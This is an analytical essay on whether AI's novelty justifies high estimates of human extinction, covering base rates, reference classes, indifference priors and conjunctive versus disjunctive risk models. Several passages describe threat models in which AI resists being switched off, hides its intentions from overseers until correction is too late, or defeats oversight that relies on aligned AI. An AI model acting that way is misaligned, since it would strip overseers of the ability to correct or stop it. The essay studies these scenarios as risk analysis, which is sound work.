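# Unprecedented technology and unprecedented outcomes: does the novelty of AI change the odds of extinction?

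## The two claims, and what a base rate is

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction is among the most disputed questions about the technology. People who expect extinction often argue that AI is unlike anything humans have built before, so the record of earlier technologies has little to teach about it. That argument contains two claims:

- The technology claim: AI is an unprecedented technology.
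- The outcome claim: AI will cause an unprecedented outcome, above all human extinction.

Either claim can be true without the other. The microwave oven heated food by a method no stove had used, but the result was hot food, which stoves already produced. Old technology can also have unprecedented results. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried knives and flew airliners of types that had been in service for almost twenty years, and they killed nearly 3,000 people, more than had died in any earlier terrorist attack.

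People also accept one of the two claims about AI without the other. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, presumes that machines will one day be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in all areas. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) insists that someone still has to explain how a superintelligence with a hostile motive would kill every human, and says he has never seen anyone do so well. The opposite combination is rarer but coherent. One route to catastrophe in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) is people using AI to design biological weapons, which someone could fear even if they regard AI as little more than a very good reference library.

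The two claims often appear close together, which makes it easy to overlook the premises that connect them. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that has long warned about AI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) hold that AI progress does not stop at human level. They also hold that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result "will be an unprecedented catastrophe". They connect these claims with further premises: a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, the goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and building such a system would be lethally dangerous. Their case therefore does not rest on novelty alone, and a critic has to address those premises.

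Philosophers had much the same argument about computers a generation ago. Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, asked whether computers had created ethical problems that need a new ethics, or only "old ethical issues in a new guise". A course text from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, credits the philosopher Herman Tavani with pointing out that it is a fallacy to infer unique ethical issues from a unique technology. Walter Maner disagreed in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, arguing that some of the issues are unique because they inherit the unique properties of the technology that creates them. Maner and Tavani can both be right. Some outcomes may well be new because the technology is new, but anyone who claims this has to identify the property responsible and show how it makes the outcome new.

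### Base rates, priors and likelihood ratios

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a garage has sold 400 used cars of one model, and the gearbox failed within a year in 20 of them. The 400 cars are the reference class, and the base rate of failure is 20 in 400, or 5 percent. A buyer who knows nothing else about a particular car can use 5 percent as a prior, which is the probability a person gives to a claim before weighing a given piece of evidence.

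Then the buyer hears a grinding noise. According to the garage's records, 12 of the 20 cars whose gearboxes failed had made this noise (60 percent), and so had 19 of the 380 whose gearboxes lasted (5 percent). The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 60 divided by 5, or 12. To combine it with the prior, the buyer turns the prior into odds (20 failures to 380 survivals, which is 1 to 19) and multiplies:

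odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 : 19) × 12 = 12 : 19

That is 12 chances in 31, about 39 percent. Counting gives the same answer, since 31 cars made the noise and 12 of them failed.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a probability unchanged. If green paint is as common among the cars that fail as among those that survive, the buyer's estimate stays at 5 percent after learning that the car is green, no matter how rare green cars are.

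The choice of reference class matters just as much. Suppose 100 of the 400 cars had once been taxis, and 12 of the 20 failures were in those cars. The base rate for a former taxi is then 12 percent, and the same noise, if it is equally strong evidence in taxis, raises the probability to about 62 percent. The base rates for all the cars and for former taxis are both correct, so the buyer has to judge whether having been a taxi tends to wear out gearboxes.

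Counts of disasters behave in the same way. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists eleven events since 1500 that killed 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, a base rate of about 2 percent a year. If the threshold is 10 percent of the population, the rate drops to 0.2 percent. These are catastrophes of all kinds, and someone asking about AI might want a different class. One could count technologies, none of which has yet caused human extinction, or species that died out after a more capable species appeared, as Freitas-Groff (2023) did. One could also count past predictions of doom, a class that has little to do with AI itself. The computer scientist Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares forecasts of AI doom to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s.

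A base rate is a count, whereas a prior is a degree of belief, which a person can hold even when there is nothing to count. Some people reject priors of this kind. In an essay that predates the current dispute, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that risk assessments fail for very improbable events in complex systems, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and tally the results. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it by the multiplication above, reply that people have to act on one-off events anyway and are better off stating how likely they think them. Either way, a percentage alone does not show whether it is based on a count.

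### How new is new?

One grade of "unprecedented" is being new in degree, with more of some quality than any predecessor had. The blogger and psychiatrist Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, defends the technology claim in this sense. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human intelligence, since nobody has a compelling argument for why it should level off just short of that. Changes in degree can also happen very fast. Bensinger and colleagues recount that AI took about a year to go from never having won a match of the board game Go against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

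A thing can also be new in kind, so that it belongs in a different category from its predecessors. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal" technology, continuous with earlier ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that they wrongly infer this continuity from the gradual arrival of AI's impacts, since even a slow, predictable change can differ in kind from everything before it. That seems right, but it shows only that a slow change can be new in kind, not that AI is.

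Something with the highest grade of novelty would be unlike anything else in every respect, and probably nothing qualifies. AI systems run on chips in data centres, companies sell them and compete over them, and governments write laws about them. Each of these features is shared with other things and so gives a reference class, good or bad. Throwing out the whole historical record would require this grade of novelty, and neither Alexander's argument nor the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor includes a case for it.

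How new a thing looks also depends on how one describes it. The de Havilland Comet, which began carrying passengers in 1952, was the first jet airliner, but it was also one more passenger vehicle in a long line that included trains and ocean liners. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after metal fatigue cracked their pressurised cabins, and 56 people died. Anyone who had reasoned in 1952 from the record of older airliners would probably have guessed too low on how often Comets would crash. They would have been about right on how many people one crash could kill, because the known number of seats limited the deaths aboard. With AI, people disagree about what would limit the deaths.

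### The dispute of September 2026

Until recently this was a debate among specialists. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on the social network X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes at length, Coxon also wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed Coxon and gave an estimate of the risk: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The estimate concerns future systems. According to ZMINA's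 *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried that the technology might soon start to improve itself.

Coxon's sentence about danger sounds like a version of the technology claim, but danger is a matter of outcomes. The sentence already includes the outcome claim, so it cannot also be a reason for it. Hubinger's number is open to a similar confusion. Axios observes that inside a laboratory a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology, while the public hears a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The public may therefore hear a forecast of deaths when the speaker means that nobody knows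 much about the technology.

The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" because extinction by AI has no baseline. A forecast of rain tomorrow rests on physics and centuries of records, she wrote, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on more than a hundred years of aviation data. (She gave Hubinger's horizon as 2030, but Hubinger had written "the next decade".) The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wrote that epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic could compare it with earlier outbreaks, but no field has a track record of predicting AI extinction. Gold argued that a percentage from a company's head of alignment science misleads people into thinking such a record exists, and advised giving the warning without the number.

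Both are right that nobody has counted anything, but the objection applies just as much to low estimates. A person who puts the risk at one in ten thousand has no baseline either. Even people sympathetic to Hubinger concede the point about method. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent "seems a not unreasonable estimate". The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hinton as also telling the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

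According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander puts the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) singles out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Pinker also rejects much of the claim that AI is an unprecedented technology, arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. His exchange with Alexander is therefore an awkward test of how the two claims connect. The views of people who accept that AI is unprecedented are more informative, because those people still have to decide what that implies about the odds of extinction.

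### Three positions on the old record

Some of them hold that the technology claim cancels the base rate for catastrophe. On this view, if a new car model has a newly designed gearbox, the garage's 5 percent describes other gearboxes and has no bearing on this one. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this view. It argues that a lack of precedent "carries little weight" against treating new technologies as plausible threats to humanity's existence. That is a case for taking the threat seriously, which is a much weaker claim than a probability of 10 or 30 percent.

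Others hold that the outcome claim needs evidence of its own. On this view, the buyer of the new model keeps roughly the 5 percent estimate until there is a grinding noise or an engineer finds a flaw in the design. Marcus argues along these lines, and so do Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Critics of their company, Mechanize, say its work will destroy the world. The three complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to which an opponent could respond. A reader of the essay objected that they would accept only empirical evidence. That objection matters because the position depends on what counts as evidence, and an engineer's drawing can be a good reason to distrust a gearbox that has never run.

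One can also hold that the old base rate counts for less and that nothing in particular replaces it. The buyer then trusts the 5 percent less than before but has no way to choose among figures from 1 to 30 percent. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, is near this position. Gowers takes the risk seriously but claims to be far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of it, and joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety partly because of that uncertainty. This need not lead to inaction. Gowers notes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. But that calculation only works if there is at least 0.1 percentage points of risk to remove, so anyone who reasons this way has already assumed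 the probability is at least that high.

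## Does an unprecedented technology cancel the base rate for catastrophe?

People who set the historical record aside rarely write out their reasoning from start to finish. Assembled from its parts, the argument goes like this:

1. AI is an unprecedented technology.
2. A base rate is informative only about cases like those in its reference class.
3. So the record of past technologies is uninformative about AI.
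4. So people can treat extinction as likely without any special evidence for it.

Step 1 can be accepted here, because the dispute is over what follows from it. Step 2 is close to true. Step 3 overstates step 2, and step 4 would not follow even if the first three steps were correct.

### Draws from the same barrel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, carefully defends step 2 in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He starts from experiments on planning. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Their past record would have given them a better forecast than their plans did. Forecasting from how similar cases turned out is called taking the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case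 at hand is called taking the inside view.

According to Yudkowsky, the outside view works for student essays because there are many past cases, they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and roughly the same causes are at work every time. A student who insists that this time will be different is therefore likely to be wrong. But there are no past cases of self-improving AI, so the outside view's success with homework is a poor reason to trust it there.

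Yudkowsky was writing against people who invoke the outside view to end a discussion, and he named the economist Robin Hanson among them. Hanson replied in the comments that the inside and outside views are ends of a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. He wanted to see the track record of people who forecast with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving." His reply is a good one, because a forecaster who gives up the outside view is left with the inside view, the method that led the students to wrongly predict they would finish ten days early. At the time, Yudkowsky offered only "weak, vague predictions" from reasoning about causes.

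In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of how closely past cases resemble the one being forecast. Past coin tosses are a highly reliable guide to the next one. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which past drivers the insurer counts, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to forecast, and they quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor see extinction by AI as different only in degree, but so much further along the spectrum that they think no reference class can justify a probability.

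Scholars call this the reference class problem, which Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe as an obstacle to estimating the probability of a single case. The philosopher Isaac Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes evidence that requires a person to adopt a base rate as a probability from evidence that merely permits it. A buyer who knows nothing else about an ordinary used car is more or less required to use the garage's 5 percent. Using a rate from past technologies for AI is at most permitted. Step 3 needs the much stronger claim that giving the old rate any weight is a mistake.

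### Every technology was once new

The usual objection to step 3 is that the record already consists of unprecedented technologies, such as the printing press, the steam engine and the nuclear reactor. Step 1 therefore still leaves AI in a reference class, that of technologies that were new in kind. The class has many members, and none of them has killed everyone. If novelty alone were enough reason to ignore the record, it would have been enough for each of those inventions, and a person who then treated extinction as likely would have been wrong every time.

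The reply is that AI is novel in a way earlier technologies were not. The host of the Limitless Podcast opened a debate by quoting Narayanan, who compares AI to electricity and the internet, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who calls it "a new species". *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo leads, attributes the difference to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The group expects the loop to begin within two to ten years and to end with models so capable that estimates of what AI cannot do become irrelevant.

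There are weak precedents even for that. Machine tools have been making better machine tools since the nineteenth century, although people did the designing. But if the reply is right about the loop, the old record would be a bad guide to how capable AI will become and still a fair guide to other things, such as how slowly hospitals and tax offices adopt new software. In a comment on a post discussed below, a reader called Vivek S argues that history is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. Electricity, television and the telephone did not automate all mental work, but Vivek S thinks it would be dubious to conclude that AI never will, because AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing it.

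The same test applies to catastrophe. Most earlier technologies stayed where people put them, stopped working when their operators left, and did not resist being switched off, which limited the damage they could do. If a future AI system lacked these features, the record of earlier technologies would be a poor guide in those respects. But this argument rests on particular properties of AI rather than on its novelty, and people can look for evidence about whether AI has those properties.

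### Reference class tennis

People who defend the base rate must choose which past cases to count. Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side picks the class of cases that favours the conclusion it already held. His 2010 essay has three examples. A blogger called taw put belief in a coming intelligence explosion into the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, with a success rate of zero. Hanson put the explosion into the class of jumps in the rate of growth, of which he counted about four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Human hunters doubled in number every 230,000 years, farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles in about 15 years. Hanson extrapolated to a next phase in which the economy would double every week or two. To show how easy it is to construct such a class, Yudkowsky proposed one with just two earlier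 members, the origin of life and the beginning of human design.

Hanson's entry shows that an outside view can produce a radical forecast. By counting past cases, he arrived at a world economy that doubles every fortnight, which would be stranger than most of what people say about AI.

Sometimes the definition of a reference class already includes the answer. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a text for a forecasting course, describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3 percent chance of winning the 2016 election. The article's reference class was candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". The class of failed prophecies has the same defect, because putting a prediction in it requires first deciding that the prediction is false.

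Yudkowsky proposes dropping the labels, listing the underlying events, and asking what can be learned from them about the new case. Hanson can accept that procedure and still disagree about the result, but both of them would at least have to explain why the cases they chose share a cause with the new one.

### "AI is different" as an answer to everything

A post published in May 2026 under a pseudonym, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, attacks the reply about grades of novelty. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, takes three arguments that the risk is overstated and shows how the same answer disposes of each:

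- Societies have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI. The answer is that slaves had human goals and limited power, and a superintelligence would have neither.
- Humans and chimpanzees do not single-mindedly maximise anything, so there is no reason to expect it of AI. The answer is that enough intelligence would find things to maximise, and ways to do it, that nobody can foresee.
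- Companies show no sign of recursive self-improvement, because shortages of computing power hold them back. The answer is that a more capable system would get around the shortage.

According to AgentMa, no fact about present systems can count against the premise, because its defenders can always say that the real subject is a superintelligence outside any sample, that enough intelligence would overcome any obstacle, and that a system nobody has specified might differ in whatever way the argument requires. AgentMa thinks this explains why well-informed people with the same facts arrive at probabilities as far apart as 0.01 and 0.5.

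The criticism is fair when a defender says only that "AI is different", but weaker when the defender names the difference. Recursive self-improvement is the best test, because AgentMa wrote that current systems showed none. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because it estimated that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If it had found no speedup, it would have had less reason to expect recursive self-improvement soon. So at least one version of the claim that AI is different makes predictions that can fail before anyone builds a superintelligence. AgentMa's complaint still applies in full to the claim that a superintelligence would find a way around every obstacle, because that claim makes no such predictions.

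AgentMa also argues that people still disagree about what ended slavery, or how much the internet added to economic output, despite having full archives. Predictions about an unprecedented system, made without such evidence, should therefore be even less reliable. A commenter called Luci, which describes itself as an autonomous AI agent and admits to having a stake in the matter, disagrees. It argues that if nobody can confidently say AI is different, nobody can confidently say it is relevantly the same, since putting a new technology into a reference class is as speculative as taking it out. Luci concludes that wide uncertainty about an outcome this bad is an argument for caution. That may be so, but people can be cautious about something improbable, so an argument for caution doesn't establish step 4, that extinction is likely.

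### Losing one number does not supply another

If step 3 were true and the record had no bearing on AI, a forecaster who had put the probability of extinction near zero because of the record would have to withdraw that estimate. But steps 1 to 3 would still not support the high probability in step 4. Similarly, if a buyer disregards the garage's 5 percent failure rate because the gearbox is a new design, that doesn't show that 60 percent of the new gearboxes will fail.

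*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* reaches about the strongest conclusion that novelty alone can support, which is that the changes AI brings could turn out to be extremely bad for humans. It assumes that AI will probably change life on Earth faster and more dramatically than anything since the dawn of the species, and that rapid change is hard to steer, especially when the technology is very novel and powerful parties want different things. The author says the argument implies nothing about how likely such a bad outcome is.

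The opposite mistake is to stop worrying because we don't know what will happen. The best-known exchange about it dates from March 2023, when the economist Tyler Cowen published an essay on the blog Marginal Revolution. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) accepts the technology claim, calling AI a truly transformational advance and saying that almost everyone alive has lived in a bubble without radical technological change. He writes that nobody really knew at the start what the printing press would bring, and that the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. So when people predict a high risk of extinction, he declines to argue on their terms: "Radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine, and thinks society should go ahead with AI.

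Alexander answered the blog Marginal Revolution (MR) in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that nobody has any idea what will happen and "Therefore, it'll be fine." His counterexample is an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. No sane person would conclude that it was safe just because nobody could predict what it would do.

Alexander then considers several ways to make Cowen's argument work. The first is that things very rarely kill humanity, so people should keep the low base rate until someone gives them a strong reason to abandon it. He replies that there is no base rate for alien starships, and that the base rate for AI depends on the reference class. The extinction rate is 0 percent across about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, but 100 percent across about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent successor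 replaced a sapient species. The second count is less reliable than he makes it sound, because some of those species may have evolved into their successors, but he offers it only to show that the choice of a base rate needs defending.

The second version gives extinction a 1 percent chance because it is one of a hundred things that could happen. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or long dead, or on their way to colonise Venus. Anyone could push the chance of disaster below half a percent by imagining more possibilities, which is absurd. The same objection applies to Cowen's phrase about "specific scenarios". Each lottery ticket is unlikely to win, but that doesn't mean nobody will. Many scenarios end in extinction, so extinction isn't necessarily unlikely just because each of them is.

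Cowen makes two better arguments than the fallacy Alexander attributes to him. He expects readers to ask whether anyone would board a plane under radical uncertainty about its landing, and replies that the old stability is ending anyway, so staying on the ground is not an option. This could be true whatever the odds of extinction, because it concerns only which choices are available. He also observes that destroying is easier than creating, so a story that ends in "boom" is much easier to tell than one about how everything hangs together. People who reason by imagining futures one at a time will therefore drift towards pessimism. This is a reason to discount vivid stories of doom, though it does not show by how much, and Alexander's reply does not address it.

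The starship frightens people because they know that anything crossing interstellar space commands far more energy than humans do, and that human history includes many meetings between strong societies and weak ones. Even so, people disagree about how to extrapolate from past cases. In the 2010 comments, Hanson said the obvious outside view of alien contact was previous examples of contact, and Yudkowsky asked why one should not extrapolate from contacts growing more peaceful as technology advanced. The starship also arrives finished, whereas people build AI, test earlier versions of it and could stop. The comparison is a good argument against "uncertain, therefore safe", but it would be a mistake to apply the same level of alarm to AI.

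An unprecedented outcome can have a well-founded probability. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of that risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size rises, and can calculate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause such a catastrophe. This gives them a theory for estimating the risk of larger impacts from smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say no such theory exists for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and government.

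### Fifty percent for total ignorance

Without a historical record or a theory, total uncertainty might itself imply a particular probability. In his reply to Cowen, Alexander argues that anyone totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" (both nonsense words), should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that anyone who gives another figure has to make a specific case for it. He wanted to stop Cowen from passing off a low estimate as pure uncertainty. His own estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 33 percent at the time, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot.

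The 50 percent figure comes from the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. Extinction gets 50 percent if the list is "extinction" and "no extinction", but 25 percent if it is "extinction", "collapse", "stagnation" and "prosperity". Alexander made this objection to the list of a hundred things the aliens might do, whose items were not equally specific or equally likely. "AI kills everyone" and "AI does anything else" are not equally specific either.

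A paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describes four ways for humanity to survive AI: science hits a barrier, society bans the research, engineers align the systems, or overseers detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four to fail. Someone with no information might give each a 50 percent chance of working if the ones before it have failed, which makes the chance of doom 6.25 percent. In a later paper, *What are the odds?* (2025), the philosopher Marco Grossi keeps the assumption of no information and changes only the list of ways to survive. For instance, some methods of oversight use AI to monitor AI, and those would fail if alignment failed.

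| How a person in total ignorance divides the possibilities | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| Doom or no doom | 50% |
| Four safeguards, each with a 50% chance | 6.25% |
| The same, but half of all oversight needs aligned AI | 9.4% |
| The same, but a third of oversight needs aligned AI and a third needs a ban | 10.4% |
| Four safeguards and one unknown safeguard | 3.1% |
| Four safeguards and four unknown safeguards | 0.39% |

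All the rows except the first come from Grossi. The highest figure is 128 times the lowest, although every row assumes the same lack of information. Some rows can be disputed. For example, Cappelen and colleagues defined the 50 percent chance for oversight as applying once alignment has failed, so perhaps it should not have included methods that need aligned AI. But a person with no information cannot say whether the 50 percent applies to oversight in general or only to the remaining methods. Grossi concludes that the unknown safeguards make it impossible to justify a number, or even a range, for the chance of doom.

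A participant in a thread on the discussion site The Motte, *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), pointed out a related problem with the bloxors. If each of 100 bloxors has a 50 percent chance of being greeblic, independently of the rest, there is only a 0.004 percent chance that 70 or more are greeblic. Someone who claimed to know nothing about bloxors would then be almost certain that fewer than 70 are greeblic. Another participant suggested treating the proportion of greeblic bloxors as the unknown. If every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50 percent chance of being greeblic, but the chance of 70 or more rises to about 31 percent. Both assumptions look neutral, yet the second makes a total of 70 or more several thousand times as likely.

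According to the thread, Alexander answered such objections in a post for subscribers, saying that one should be neutral only about elementary statements, not compounds of them. A participant asked how anyone could know that "this bloxor is greeblic" is elementary without understanding the words. "AI will cause human extinction" is surely a compound, since many different events would make it true.

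*On Having No Clue* makes the general point that justifying equal probabilities is circular. A person has to say that the chosen way of dividing up the possibilities is reasonable, and the only ground for saying so is that its parts are equally probable. This reasoning hides an assumption that should be stated openly. Some philosophers would rather have no exact number at all, and *Should you go with your best guess?* defends indeterminate beliefs for situations in which any precise figure would be arbitrary. That position is respectable, although it makes decisions harder. But a defender of step 4 can't adopt it, because someone whose belief about extinction is indeterminate cannot also call extinction likely.

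### Which claim is extraordinary?

Another way to fill the gap is to assign a burden of proof. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and criticizes the book for offering "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead. Barnett and colleagues also expected to find evidence in the book and reported that they did not.

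People on the other side accept the rule. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, begins with it and then argues that transformative AI within a few decades "is not as extraordinary a claim as one might think". Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. His thesis is a form of the technology claim, and showing that it is fairly ordinary would not make extinction ordinary too.

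In the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, "extraordinary" means having a low prior, so people who disagree about the prior can accept the rule and still disagree about who has to produce the evidence. The reviewer in *Reason* finds it extraordinary to claim that a product will kill every human being. Yudkowsky finds it extraordinary to claim that people will build something much more intelligent than themselves, with methods they barely understand, and remain in charge of it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found the same two starting points among forecasters they had brought together to debate AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called this "null hypothesis football": one side assumes the risk is zero until someone proves otherwise, and the other assumes danger until someone proves safety.

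Early in 2020, by Alexander's account, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. When asked for evidence that it could not, they said they needed none, because that was the null hypothesis. Alexander also assumes that an untested drug does not cure cancer, because most things do not. The doctors' assumption had no such support, because several other coronaviruses, including SARS, were already known to spread between people. A lack of studies justifies doubt only when a good base rate supports that doubt, so arguments about the burden of proof depend on the choice of reference class.

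Burdens of proof make more sense as rules for action. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, while a defendant does not have to show innocence. Lawmakers chose those rules because of the harm each kind of mistake would do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can forecast the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it. Either argument may be right about policy, but neither is a reason to think extinction more or less likely.

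### Default-success and default-failure

People who seem to disagree about uncertainty are often actually disagreeing about what happens when nobody does anything special. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* distinguishes default-success situations from default-failure situations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) In a default-success situation, accidents are rare, and many things must go wrong together to cause one. A modern airliner crashes only if, say, bad weather, a garbled message and a skipped checklist coincide. In a default-failure situation, success requires many things to go right together. A new computer program usually crashes on its first run, and fixing one bug only exposes the next.

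Whether a model treats survival or catastrophe as the default can greatly change its result, even with identical inputs. Suppose catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. If survival instead requires six things to go right, with the same 80 percent chances, the probability of survival is 26 percent and that of catastrophe is 74 percent. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites well-known examples of both approaches. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model has six conditions that must all hold for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, while Soares argued in 2022 that any one of several conditions would be enough to cause one.

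Uncertainty also affects the risk estimate differently under the two defaults. The essay imagines Alice, who puts the risk high, and Bob, who tells her to lower her number because people are bad at predicting new technology. If AI is a default-success case, Bob is right. If it is a default-failure case, being wrong about the details is no more reassuring than it would be for a company whose security engineers did not understand their own system. The essay reports that people have used Bob's argument to lower 10 percent to 0.5 and 90 percent to 10, which suggests that it does not support any particular number. Bob's uncertainty still justifies a small reduction. As an illustration, the essay starts with a model in which doom is 99 percent likely and lowers the figure to 90, because surprises such as an unexpected treaty could help.

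Default-success needs justification, usually from a long run of similar systems, frequent tests and the chance to learn from accidents. Aviation has all of these now but had few of them in 1910. According to the essay, default-failure is typical of first attempts and of contests with a competent adversary, such as hackers, and a footnote adds that AGI is both. One commenter objected that default-failure requires a model of what AI would be like, and that the usual model, in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random and unfriendly goal, is itself disputed. The author agreed that the default needs a model.

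Combining default-failure with step 3 raises a further problem. The evidence that first attempts fail comes from past technologies such as rockets, prototypes and software, so anyone who relies on it is still using the historical record, only a different part of it. Most of the failures in that part were also recoverable. When a rocket explodes on the pad, the engineers build another. The record supports a high probability that the first attempt at controlling a superintelligence would go wrong in some way, but it doesn't show whether the people involved would survive to make a second. The essay adds that link as a separate premise, that the default outcome of getting superhuman AI wrong is human extinction.

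Another commenter asked whether people would get repeated chances to fix mistakes. If AGI grows out of language models that reason in readable English, the commenter suggested, engineers could inspect the reasoning and correct failures as they appear, much as programmers fix ordinary bugs. Pessimists expect the failure that matters to come from a system that can hide its intentions until it is too late to correct it. AI could be unprecedented in either case. Choosing between these views requires knowing how early a dangerous system would show warning signs, and whether people could still switch it off by then.

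## What novelty alone does to a probability

Someone who accepts the technology claim can work out how far novelty should move an estimate of extinction without knowing anything else about AI, such as whether a dangerous system would show warning signs or whether anyone could switch it off. The answer depends on where novelty enters the calculation, and each version needs an assumption that has to be defended. The numbers here are illustrations chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and none of them estimates the real risk from AI.

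### Novelty as evidence

The simplest method treats "this technology is unprecedented" as a piece of evidence, like the grinding noise at the garage. Say the prior probability that a major technology will cause human extinction is 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = share of extinction-causing technologies that are this novel ÷ share of harmless technologies that are this novel

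("Harmless" means only that the technology did not cause extinction.) Nobody can count the top share, because no technology has caused extinction. But a share cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the bottom share. If one harmless technology in ten was as novel as AI, the odds rise at most tenfold:

(1 : 999) × 10 = 10 : 999, or about 1 percent

People who call AI unprecedented usually mean something stronger, that no harmless technology was as novel. Suppose this is true of a list of 100 harmless technologies. Putting that share, zero, at the bottom of the fraction would make the ratio infinite and extinction certain, but the list is too short to support that conclusion. A more careful estimate of the share might be 1 in 102, using a rule explained below. The odds then rise at most 102-fold, to 102 to 999, or a probability of about 9 percent.

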